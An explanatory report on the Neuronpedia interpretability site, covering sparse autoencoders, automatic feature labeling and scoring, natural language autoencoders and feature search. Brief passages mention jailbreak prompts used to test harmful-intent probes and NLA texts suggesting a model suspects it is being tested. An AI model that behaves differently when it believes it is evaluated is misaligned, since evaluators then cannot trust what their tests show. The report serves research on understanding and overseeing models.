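# Neuronpedia's tools for steering, searching and explaining the features of language models

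## What Neuronpedia is and what its tools work on

Neuronpedia is an open-source website and programming interface for examining what happens inside language models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023. A visitor can look up one of tens of millions of small internal components of a model, read a short description of what it responds to, test it on their own sentence, and strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. The site serves interpretability research, a part of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. Most of the components on the site are "features" in a technical sense of the word.

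### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector kept for each token. Anyone who has the model's weights can stop the computation after a given layer and copy out that vector, which consists of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers.

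The obvious thing to study is the single neuron, a hidden unit in one of the model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately). Its activation is one number. Many neurons seemed to stand for more than one thing, although early researchers had hoped that each would stand for only one. Researchers call this polysemanticity. In the best-known case, which Cammarata retells in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

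The usual explanation is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents as a hypothesis. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, but a model has more concepts to represent than a layer has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere little with one another as long as few are present on any one token. The drawback is that one neuron takes part in many directions, and so fires on unrelated texts.

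If that is right, the thing to look for is the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$x \approx W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

$x$ is the model's activation vector at one place in the model and one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f$, with one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ leaves no entry negative and sets nearly all entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain. If only features 7 and 301 fire on a token, with values 4 and 1.5, the reconstruction is 4 times column 7 of $W_{dec}$, plus 1.5 times column 301, plus the fixed offset $b_{dec}$.

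A feature is therefore one entry in a learned dictionary. Its activation, $f_i$, is how strongly it fires on a token, and its feature vector, column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. An explainer by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) shows how the two work together, using a "cat" feature as an example. If you raise the feature's entry in $f$, run the decoder and put the result back into the model, the model continues its computation from a vector with more "cat" in it.

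To train an SAE, Lieberum and colleagues penalise the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction, and add a second penalty proportional to the number of features that fire. A heavier second penalty leaves fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction, so they released several SAEs for each place, trained at different settings. Their $\sigma$, called JumpReLU, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which is learned during training. They also hold the columns of $W_{dec}$ to length one during training, so that a feature's activation alone measures how far it moves the reconstruction. The concepts are not specified in advance, so the resulting features have numbers but no names.

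The decoder's output only approximately equals the original activations, and the difference affects the model's performance. To measure this effect, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the original activations in the running model with the reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss in performance was consistently greater for the residual stream than for the outputs of MLP blocks or attention (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens), probably because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream. They also prefer to call a dictionary entry a "latent" rather than a "feature", to distinguish it from the concepts that the model itself may use. Neuronpedia uses both words for the entry, and whether a given entry matches a concept has to be checked.

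Gemma Scope alone contains more than 30 million features, many of them probably overlapping, in over 400 SAEs. Neuronpedia groups features by source, its term for one set of features at one place in one model. For example, the source name 20-gemmascope-res-16k stands for layer 20 (counting from zero), the Gemma Scope collection, the residual stream, and a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

The case for using an SAE at all looks weaker than when Gemma Scope came out. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the image model. He estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation)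 in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps explain the disagreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings: when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. So the texts that activate a neuron may well look unrelated even when its effect on the output is consistent.

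The question is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% allowance. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This counts against the idea that large models are simple to read neuron by neuron, though it does not test whether each neuron has a single function. Whatever the answer, most of Neuronpedia's tools also work on neurons, because a neuron, like a feature, has an activation and an output direction. In 2026 the site released a large set of neuron data.

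### The feature page

Every tool on the site starts from the feature page, whose address consists of the model, the source and the feature's number. The page shows the feature's label, if it has one, and the texts on which the feature fired most strongly. It also lists the top positive logits, which are the output tokens that the feature makes most likely, and the negative ones, which it makes least likely. The density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled one feature "terms related to audio calibration and measurement variations". Its density is 0.044%, or about one token in 2,300. Its top ten positive logits include "drift" and "systematic", which fit the label, but also fragments such as "ikh" and "ffen", which don't obviously fit anything. Readers can also type a sentence into a test box to see which of its tokens activate the feature. This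 helps because the strongest examples can mislead: they may all fit one concept even though the feature also fires more weakly on unrelated text. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, demonstrates such a test with feature 650 at layer 6 of GPT2-Small, a "measurement" feature.

### How the project got here

The site covered neurons before it covered SAEs. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he built it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT2-Small, a small OpenAI model from 2019. He used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and from Neuroscope, a catalogue of neurons by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The site soon became a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Lin hoped to use the explanations to train models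 that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 of them.

Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024 he closed it and turned the site into a tool for people working on SAEs, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained SAEs for GPT2-Small. These researchers needed such a tool because even a small model yields hundreds of thousands of features, and somebody has to compute, store and display the examples for each one. If SAEs turned out to be a bad idea, Lin and Bloom wanted the site to help researchers discover that quickly. The programming interface followed in March 2024. It lets a researcher's own program do what a visitor does by hand, and the site's team describes it as the world's first for interpretability.

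On 31 March 2025 Lin released the code and the data, because his team's engineering time limited how many collaborations with research groups it could take on. Each collaboration had added something to the site. With the code open, researchers could write the technical part themselves and leave the interface and the scaling to the team. They could also run a private copy with their own models and data.

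Lin's larger reason is safety. He writes that advanced AI might turn out to be well disposed towards people without anyone's effort, but that there is no benefit in assuming so. In his view, understanding models better would improve the chance of aligning them, that is, getting them to act as people intend, before they become very powerful. He adds that raising the probability of a good outcome by even 0.01% would save a great many lives in expectation, though the figure is illustrative and he does not try to show that the site achieves it. He also writes that interpretability is an unsolved problem, and that anyone who says otherwise is "trying to sell you something and/or misinformed". That caution also applies to the labels and features on his own site.

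The 2025 release covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar items, over 50 million explanations and more than four terabytes of data. In November of that year the site added Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then its biggest model, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. By the autumn of 2026 Neuronpedia's front page listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. The models range from GPT2-Small and the even smaller Pythia-70M to Google's Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same page lets users search 50 million features and vectors, fewer than the site held in 2025, so either the search leaves some out or the figure is old.

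The makers of all 40 models have published the weights. The tools require access to a model's residual stream, which a company's chat window doesn't provide. The flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore missing, although all three companies have contributed research or models to the site.

The front page lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among the project's supporters. Anthropic therefore both funds the site and developed several of the methods it features. This report does not cover some of those methods, such as circuit tracing, which follows a chain of features from prompt to answer.

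Showing stored examples takes little computation, but for live tests and steering the site has to run the model. Since August 2026 it has done so with interp-engine, an open-source program written by Lin's team. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the post that accompanied the release, compares interp-engine with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Interp-engine's throughput, the amount of work done per second, was more than 40 times as high. In a side-by-side demonstration of one interpretability method, it finished about seven times faster with the same outputs. It builds on vLLM, a library for serving language models quickly, and adds 34 standard points where a program can read or change the activations. These points have the same names in every model from GPT2 to Gemma 4. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models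 and found errors in some of the other engines. Users get higher request limits and can work with longer texts and larger models.

### One feature, start to finish

Feature 141,630 in the source 16-gemmascope-2-res-262k belongs to the version of Gemma 3 27B that Google trained to follow instructions. Its page on Neuronpedia draws on 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "the concept of drift". A researcher could find it without knowing its number by searching the labels for "drift". They could also run a sentence about a boat slipping its mooring through the model and see which features fire most; if the label is right, this one should be among them. They could then save it to a list with other features about gradual change. To steer with it, they would add its feature vector to the residual stream at layer 16 while the model writes, and see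 whether the answers begin to wander.

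## How features get automatic labels, and how the labels are scored

Tens of millions of features are too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels on Neuronpedia, a practice called auto-interp. A program first collects texts on which a feature fires. A language model, called the explainer, then describes what those texts have in common, and this description becomes the label on the feature page.

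### Writing a label

Until mid-2025 the site's main method was oai_token-act-pair. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed it at OpenAI for single neurons, as described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and Lin adapted their code to newer models. The explainer receives each text as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation. It guesses what the neuron or feature responds to from the tokens with high activations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 this way. More than 1,000 of the labels, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote.

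Neuronpedia first labeled SAE features with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Lin and Bloom (2024) called its labels "not currently amazing" in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. The explainers have since improved a great deal, but their labels still differ. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists two labels for feature 19,238 at layer 15 of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 mini wrote that the feature responds to numeric percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to fixed-rate securities and calculations of their yield and price. The feature should sometimes fire on the result of an opinion poll if the first label is right, but not if the second is.

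The method can also miss what a feature does to the model's output, because the explainer is given only the text that goes into the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or might be counting sentences. The research group EleutherAI found a real case in 2024, in a small Pythia model. One feature fired on unrelated function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer could not find a pattern in them. When it was also given the top positive logits, which included "her", "she" and "herself", it identified the feature as one that promotes female pronouns.

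Neuronpedia's second main method, np_max-act-logits, uses this information. According to Lin (2025) in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the explainer gets the token with the highest activation in each text, a separate list of the tokens that come right after those peaks, and the top positive logits. The settings on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page add 24 tokens of text around each peak and limit the logits to ten. The prompt specifies a few words at most and gives examples of padding to avoid.

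Lin's examples come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The old method described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities", because its top logits were all cities. Another feature fired on various tokens that were always followed by the digit 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labeled it "citation numbers" under the old method, while the new method gave "say 8". The logits were unrelated to the number, so the new label came from the list of following tokens. For a third feature, the new method replaced a 23-word description with the single word "sounds".

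Lin concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that span longer texts, because the explainer often works from lists of tokens without their full context. He had not yet found a case of this. The short labels on the site can also differ widely for the same feature. For feature 1 in the source 0-gemmascope-res-16k, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example text is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so one explainer seems to have described the syllable and the other the kind of document. Another label, by OpenAI's o3, includes part of the prompt: "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions".

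In late 2025 Neuronpedia relabeled part of Gemma Scope with a "General Explainer", a prompt designed for models that reason before they answer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It relabeled only some layers, for instance five of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so labels within one model differ in age and quality.

A general prompt can also fail on an unusual model. In April 2026 the site added a small Python-only model from OpenAI, and the existing explainers kept returning labels like "snippets of code". Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a new explainer for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations are also meaningful in this model, so each neuron gets two labels. For example, one neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function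 "sorted".

### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues also introduced the first way to score a label, called simulation. A second language model gets the label and a set of texts, but not the activations. It predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

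Lin complained about this score when Neuronpedia was still a game. If a neuron fires most strongly on "cat" in the phrases "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. EleutherAI described the same weakness with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" still reaches a high correlation, because it marks all the real cases and the test includes few texts where "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't". A label that is too narrow, such as one that mentions only "don't", lowers the score more because the simulator misses real cases.

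This affects how much one can conclude from the explanation game. According to Lin, half of the more than 10,000 explanations that players submitted scored higher than GPT-4's. That fits OpenAI's finding that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. But the players could see the scores and were competing for them, so some of their advantage may have come from learning which wordings worked well with the simulator. People have probably since lost that advantage. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as labels by a human.

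EleutherAI instead proposed treating the label as a classifier that should pick out the texts where the feature fires and reject the others. It proposed two tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the label and several short texts, then decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether those are the tokens where the feature fires. A label that gives the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both.

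Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the formula for fuzzing:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of examples in which the feature fires, and $TP$ is how many of those the model accepts. $N$ is the number in which it doesn't fire, and $TN$ is how many of those the model rejects. The site sorts the activating texts by strength into ten groups and takes ten from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. It adds 100 texts in which the feature doesn't fire and marks random tokens in them. If the model classifies 80 of the 100 active examples and 90 of the 100 inactive ones correctly, the score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A model that accepted everything would score 0.5.

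For a rare feature, a label that scores 0.85 can still produce far more false positives than correct matches. The audio-calibration feature has a density of 0.044%, so it fires on about 440 tokens in a million. Someone who used a label with the error rates above to pick out single tokens in a million tokens of ordinary text would find 352 of the 440, but would also pick out about 100,000 tokens on which the feature does not fire.

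The choice of inactive examples also matters. In EleutherAI's original version, the wrongly marked tokens were in texts that did activate the feature, so the model had to know exactly which token activated it. It did very poorly on these examples, possibly because the task was too hard. On Neuronpedia, the wrongly marked tokens are in texts that never activate the feature, and the model can often reject these texts by their subject alone. EleutherAI also tried asking a model to write new sentences from a label. For a significant fraction of labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. The problem may have been the writing model, but the labels may also have left out necessary context.

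Paulo and colleagues compared the costs of these methods, using 100 texts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the activations in 700 texts, and correlated those ratings with the scores. The embedding method in the last row uses a small network instead of a large model. The network turns texts into vectors, and the method tests whether the label's vector is closer to those of activating texts than to those of other texts.

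| Method | What the scorer judges | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires in the text | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Closeness of label and text | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing takes less compute than simulation and matches human judgment more closely. Its scores also agree best with simulation scores, because both methods depend on finding the right token. Detection scores agree less well with simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

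They also found a problem with how most labels are made. An explainer that sees only the strongest activations writes a concise, specific label that fits those examples well but fails on weaker ones. When the examples come from the whole range of activations, the label covers more cases but may become too vague to be useful. Tests that use only the strongest activations miss this problem. Both of Neuronpedia's main methods draw on top activations, so their labels are likely to be most reliable where the feature fires most strongly. All four scores in the table concern when a feature fires. They don't measure whether its label also predicts what happens when someone steers with it.

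### What a high score shows about a feature

A label can predict a feature's activations well even if the feature reflects nothing that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. In many settings the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. In a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores dropped almost to chance, so fuzzing does not score every set of features highly.

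The likely explanation is that text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Most words are rare, and even a random network computes something different for "cat" than for "Tuesday". An SAE can pick up that difference and produce a feature that fires on "cat". The label "the word 'cat'" is then correct and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the random models, most features fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models the features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

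Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. Their result is that the average score can't show that an SAE has found learned concepts. The gap between trained and random models was clear in the smallest Pythia models and narrowed in the larger ones, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia includes models well beyond that size, and the gap could be even narrower for them, though the trend may not continue.

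In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed every feature vector at a random direction and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another they let the vectors move only a little from their random start, and in a third they froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs reached an auto-interp score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This is more worrying for Neuronpedia than the earlier result, because it involves a real model that the site hosts. A feature with a good label may still have a largely arbitrary vector, and steering uses that vector.

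A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be meaningless or the explainer may have described a meaningful feature badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the label. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. On 105 features of a small model, people succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results correlated with theirs at 0.83. The test shows whether a feature's examples belong together, but it would presumably not rule out the features of a random network, since four texts containing "cat" are easy to tell from one without it.

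### How many labels have a score

Neuronpedia's published totals count labels but not scores, so the share of labels with a score is unknown.

Some labels have no scores. GPT-4o mini gave feature 26,187 in the source 0-mlp-sm of Pythia-70M the label "references to steering mechanisms", and Neuronpedia displays "No Scores" beside it. The same notice appears for a feature in another layer of that model, labeled "mentions of 'people' in various contexts". Some entries have no label. In April 2025, for example, a GPT2-Small page read "No Explanations Found". Visitors can request a new label on the page and choose the method and the explainer.

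The cost of scoring is one reason to expect that many labels lack scores. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features costs about $200. At the rate in their table, scoring the same million by fuzzing would cost about $6,800. Scoring the 50 million labels in the 2025 release would cost roughly $340,000, a lot for a free site. A reader who finds a label without a score can still check it in the test box, ideally including some sentences that should not activate the feature if the label is right.

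### Turning an activation directly into text

Since May 2026 Neuronpedia has also offered natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which do without a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation vector $h$ in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few paragraphs $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the text and tries to recover the vector:

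$$z \sim AV(h), \qquad \hat{h} = AR(z), \qquad \text{reward} = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning then rewards texts that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the original. The idea is the same as in an SAE, but with prose in place of the list of active features.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

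NLA texts helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the text for a half-finished couplet mentioned a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. The model produced the new rhyme in about half the attempts.

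Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) also tried giving the verbalizer an SAE's feature vector in place of an activation. For some features, this produced a passable label that matched the top texts. They write that they don't know why this works and that readers should take it "with a massive block of salt". They also built three scores on the same models. One uses the reconstructor to turn a label into a vector and compares it with the feature vector, and it almost always gave very poor results. The other two compare the label with what the verbalizer writes about the feature, and work somewhat better. These two measure whether two automatic descriptions agree, and both could be wrong.

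A feature keeps the same label every time it fires, so a mistake in the label, usually that it is too broad or too narrow, repeats. A researcher can find the mistake by testing more texts and correct it once. An NLA's verbalizer, by contrast, writes a new text for each activation and may invent something new each time. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these texts usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post about tests on one Qwen model, found that most of the names in the texts were false. An additional reward for names that appear in the prompt reduced the problem.

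A reader can use the prompt to check whether an NLA text has invented a detail, such as a king, but not to check a claim about what the model is thinking, such as that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test such claims indirectly. When they rewrote artificial prompts to look more like real use, the NLA texts mentioned a suspected test less often.

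## Searching for features, collecting them and exporting the data

A single source on Neuronpedia can hold 262,000 features, and a researcher interested in one concept has to find the few that might represent it. The site can search the labels, run a text through the model and list the features that fire, or break such a list down by token, and each kind of search misses different things.

### Searching the labels

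Search by explanation compares a query with the features' labels by meaning, so a search for "cat" also returns labels such as "feline", "tabby" and "animal". The notes that accompany Neuronpedia's code explain how this works. An OpenAI model turns the query into an embedding, here a vector of 256 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the site returns the features whose labels lie closest to the query. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $q$ and $e$ is their cosine similarity:

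$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A visitor can search the whole site, or only one release, one model or chosen sources.

This search doesn't run the model under study, so it works even for models the site offers no live tests for, but it can be no better than the labels. For example, a search for "science" would find the Gemma Scope feature labeled "con" and "science/tech" only through the second label. EleutherAI's feature for female pronouns would have been even harder to find before the explainer was given its top logits. A feature without a label can't appear in the results. An empty result may therefore mean that the model has no such feature, or only that nobody has described it well.

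### Searching with a text

Search via inference finds features by their activations on a text rather than by their labels. The visitor enters a text, and the site runs it through the model and the SAEs and returns a ranked list of the features that fired. The list can cover many layers at once, or the visitor can limit it to certain layers. By default, the site ranks features by their highest activation on any token. If the visitor selects certain tokens, the site instead ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens.

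When Neuronpedia's team selected the words "Great Expectations", the top result was a feature that fires on "Great", which wouldn't help someone looking for a feature for the novel. Such results are likely because the default ranking sums each feature's activations on the selected words. A feature with an activation of 30 on "Great" and 0 on "Expectations" outranks one with 12 on each, even though the second responds to the whole title. Raw activations are also hard to compare across layers. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to get longer in later layers, and the default ranking probably favours features from those layers.

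The results also depend on the text. A feature for deception will appear only if the text makes the model represent deception. Typing the word "deception" may bring up only features for the word itself, so a story in which somebody lies would be a better query.

Search via inference needs a running copy of the model, which the site does not provide for every release. Around the start of 2026, Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page and its page for a set of SAEs by EleutherAI, *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, offered label search but not search via inference. Visitors had to ask the team to enable it.

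### Searching token by token

In April 2025 the site added TopK Search by Token. Before then, people interested only in specific tokens had to filter the results of an inference search by hand (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*). The new search lists the strongest features for each token. Below that, it ranks all the features by the number of tokens they fired on, though visitors can choose to rank them by highest activation or density instead. In Lin's example, a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. Clicking on a feature opens its page over the results, so the visitor can test it or steer with it immediately.

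The search has two filters. One hides the special token that marks the beginning of a text, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. The other is a density threshold, which hides features that activate on a large share of all tokens. Such features appear in almost every search and usually provide little information about the text being searched.

The main drawback is that the search covers only one source at a time. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a researcher who doesn't know which layers represent a concept might have to repeat the search 26 times, or start with search via inference to narrow down the layers. The density filter can also hide the feature the researcher wants, as Lin found when he looked for one that fires on words starting with "z".

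### The "starts with z" feature

Lin chose this target because SAEs are notoriously bad at it, due to feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with "z" and a specific one for "zebra". Both should fire on "zebra". But training penalises the SAE for every feature that fires, and the SAE can avoid one activation by adding the "starts with z" direction to the vector of the "zebra" feature. The general feature then no longer needs to fire on "zebra", and the reconstruction is just as good. The general feature's label is still "words that start with z", and its top examples all fit, so its feature page doesn't show that it misses "zebra".

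Matryoshka SAEs, which get their name from Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to reduce this problem. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct the activations with its full dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do it with several shorter versions of the dictionary, each made up of the first $m$ features:

$$L_{rec} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ is the set of lengths, which might be 1,000, 4,000 and 32,000. If "zebra" is feature 20,000, the first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activation on "zebra" without it. Training then encourages the general feature to fire, if it is among them. The method is less effective at keeping the general feature active when both features fall within the shortest length.

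Lin used a Matryoshka SAE that David Chanin, one of the researchers who described absorption, had trained for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He entered several words starting with "z" into the token search. He had to raise the density threshold because the filter would otherwise have removed a feature for all such words, which should fire on far more texts than one for "zebra". He found a candidate and tested it through Neuronpedia's API on 427 English Scrabble words that start with "z", all of which activated it.

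The feature missed none of the 427 words, but the reported results don't measure false alarms because they cover only words that start with "z". A feature that fired on every English word would also have scored 427 out of 427. A fuller test would add words that start with other letters, including some with a "z" elsewhere, such as "pizza" and "jazz".

The list may also have been easier than its length suggests. Many Scrabble words are so rare that they probably span several tokens, and a rare word is unlikely to have its own feature that could absorb the general one. Common words such as "zero" and "zone" are harder cases, but the list has few of them.

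Lin's team found some absorption in the same SAE when they ran a broader test from SAE Bench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. This test covers first letters in general. The mean absorption score was 0.05, where 0 would mean no absorption. At that rate, about 21 of the 427 words would have failed to activate the feature. Either "z" has unusually little absorption or the word list avoided the difficult cases. The test also found an average of 1.12 features per letter, so most letters had a single main feature. Lin writes that none of this means he has solved absorption.

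### Whether one feature covers a concept

Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. Most concepts that matter for safety, such as harmful intent, can't be checked against a word list, and a feature whose label seems to match such a concept may cover only part of it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that learn from labeled examples, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They then tested the probes on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that differed from the training data. A linear probe on the full activation vector was nearly perfect, even on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature did not fit even the training examples. A probe on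 about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the full probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team found that a probe trained on the SAE's complete reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, which no search of its features could recover. The concept may also be spread over many features, but this result suggests that is not the full explanation.

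Peng, Movva and colleagues responded to results of this kind in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). If researchers already know the concept, they can collect examples and train a probe, so they don't need an SAE. If they don't know what to look for, they have nothing to label, and a list of candidate concepts is useful even if each feature is imperfect. I find this distinction convincing for search, and it favours search via inference, where a text can bring up a feature that nobody thought to look for. Label search starts from a concept the researcher can already name. It can still save time, but for a concept such as harmful intent, a trained probe is the better detector.

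*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar ranking for neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on each neuron's strongest examples, its automatic description and the concepts it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

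### Lists, links and the programming interface

Researchers can save the features they find to a list and share it. Each feature page has its own link, and other websites can embed the page. Bloom used such lists early on to present groups of features from his GPT2-Small SAEs.

According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site saves the results of inference and token searches because running one again would take about ten seconds, or much longer when its processors are busy. Each search has a link, and other people can see the search only if they have that link. The site doesn't save one-off tests on a feature page, so researchers who want a record of those have to keep their own.

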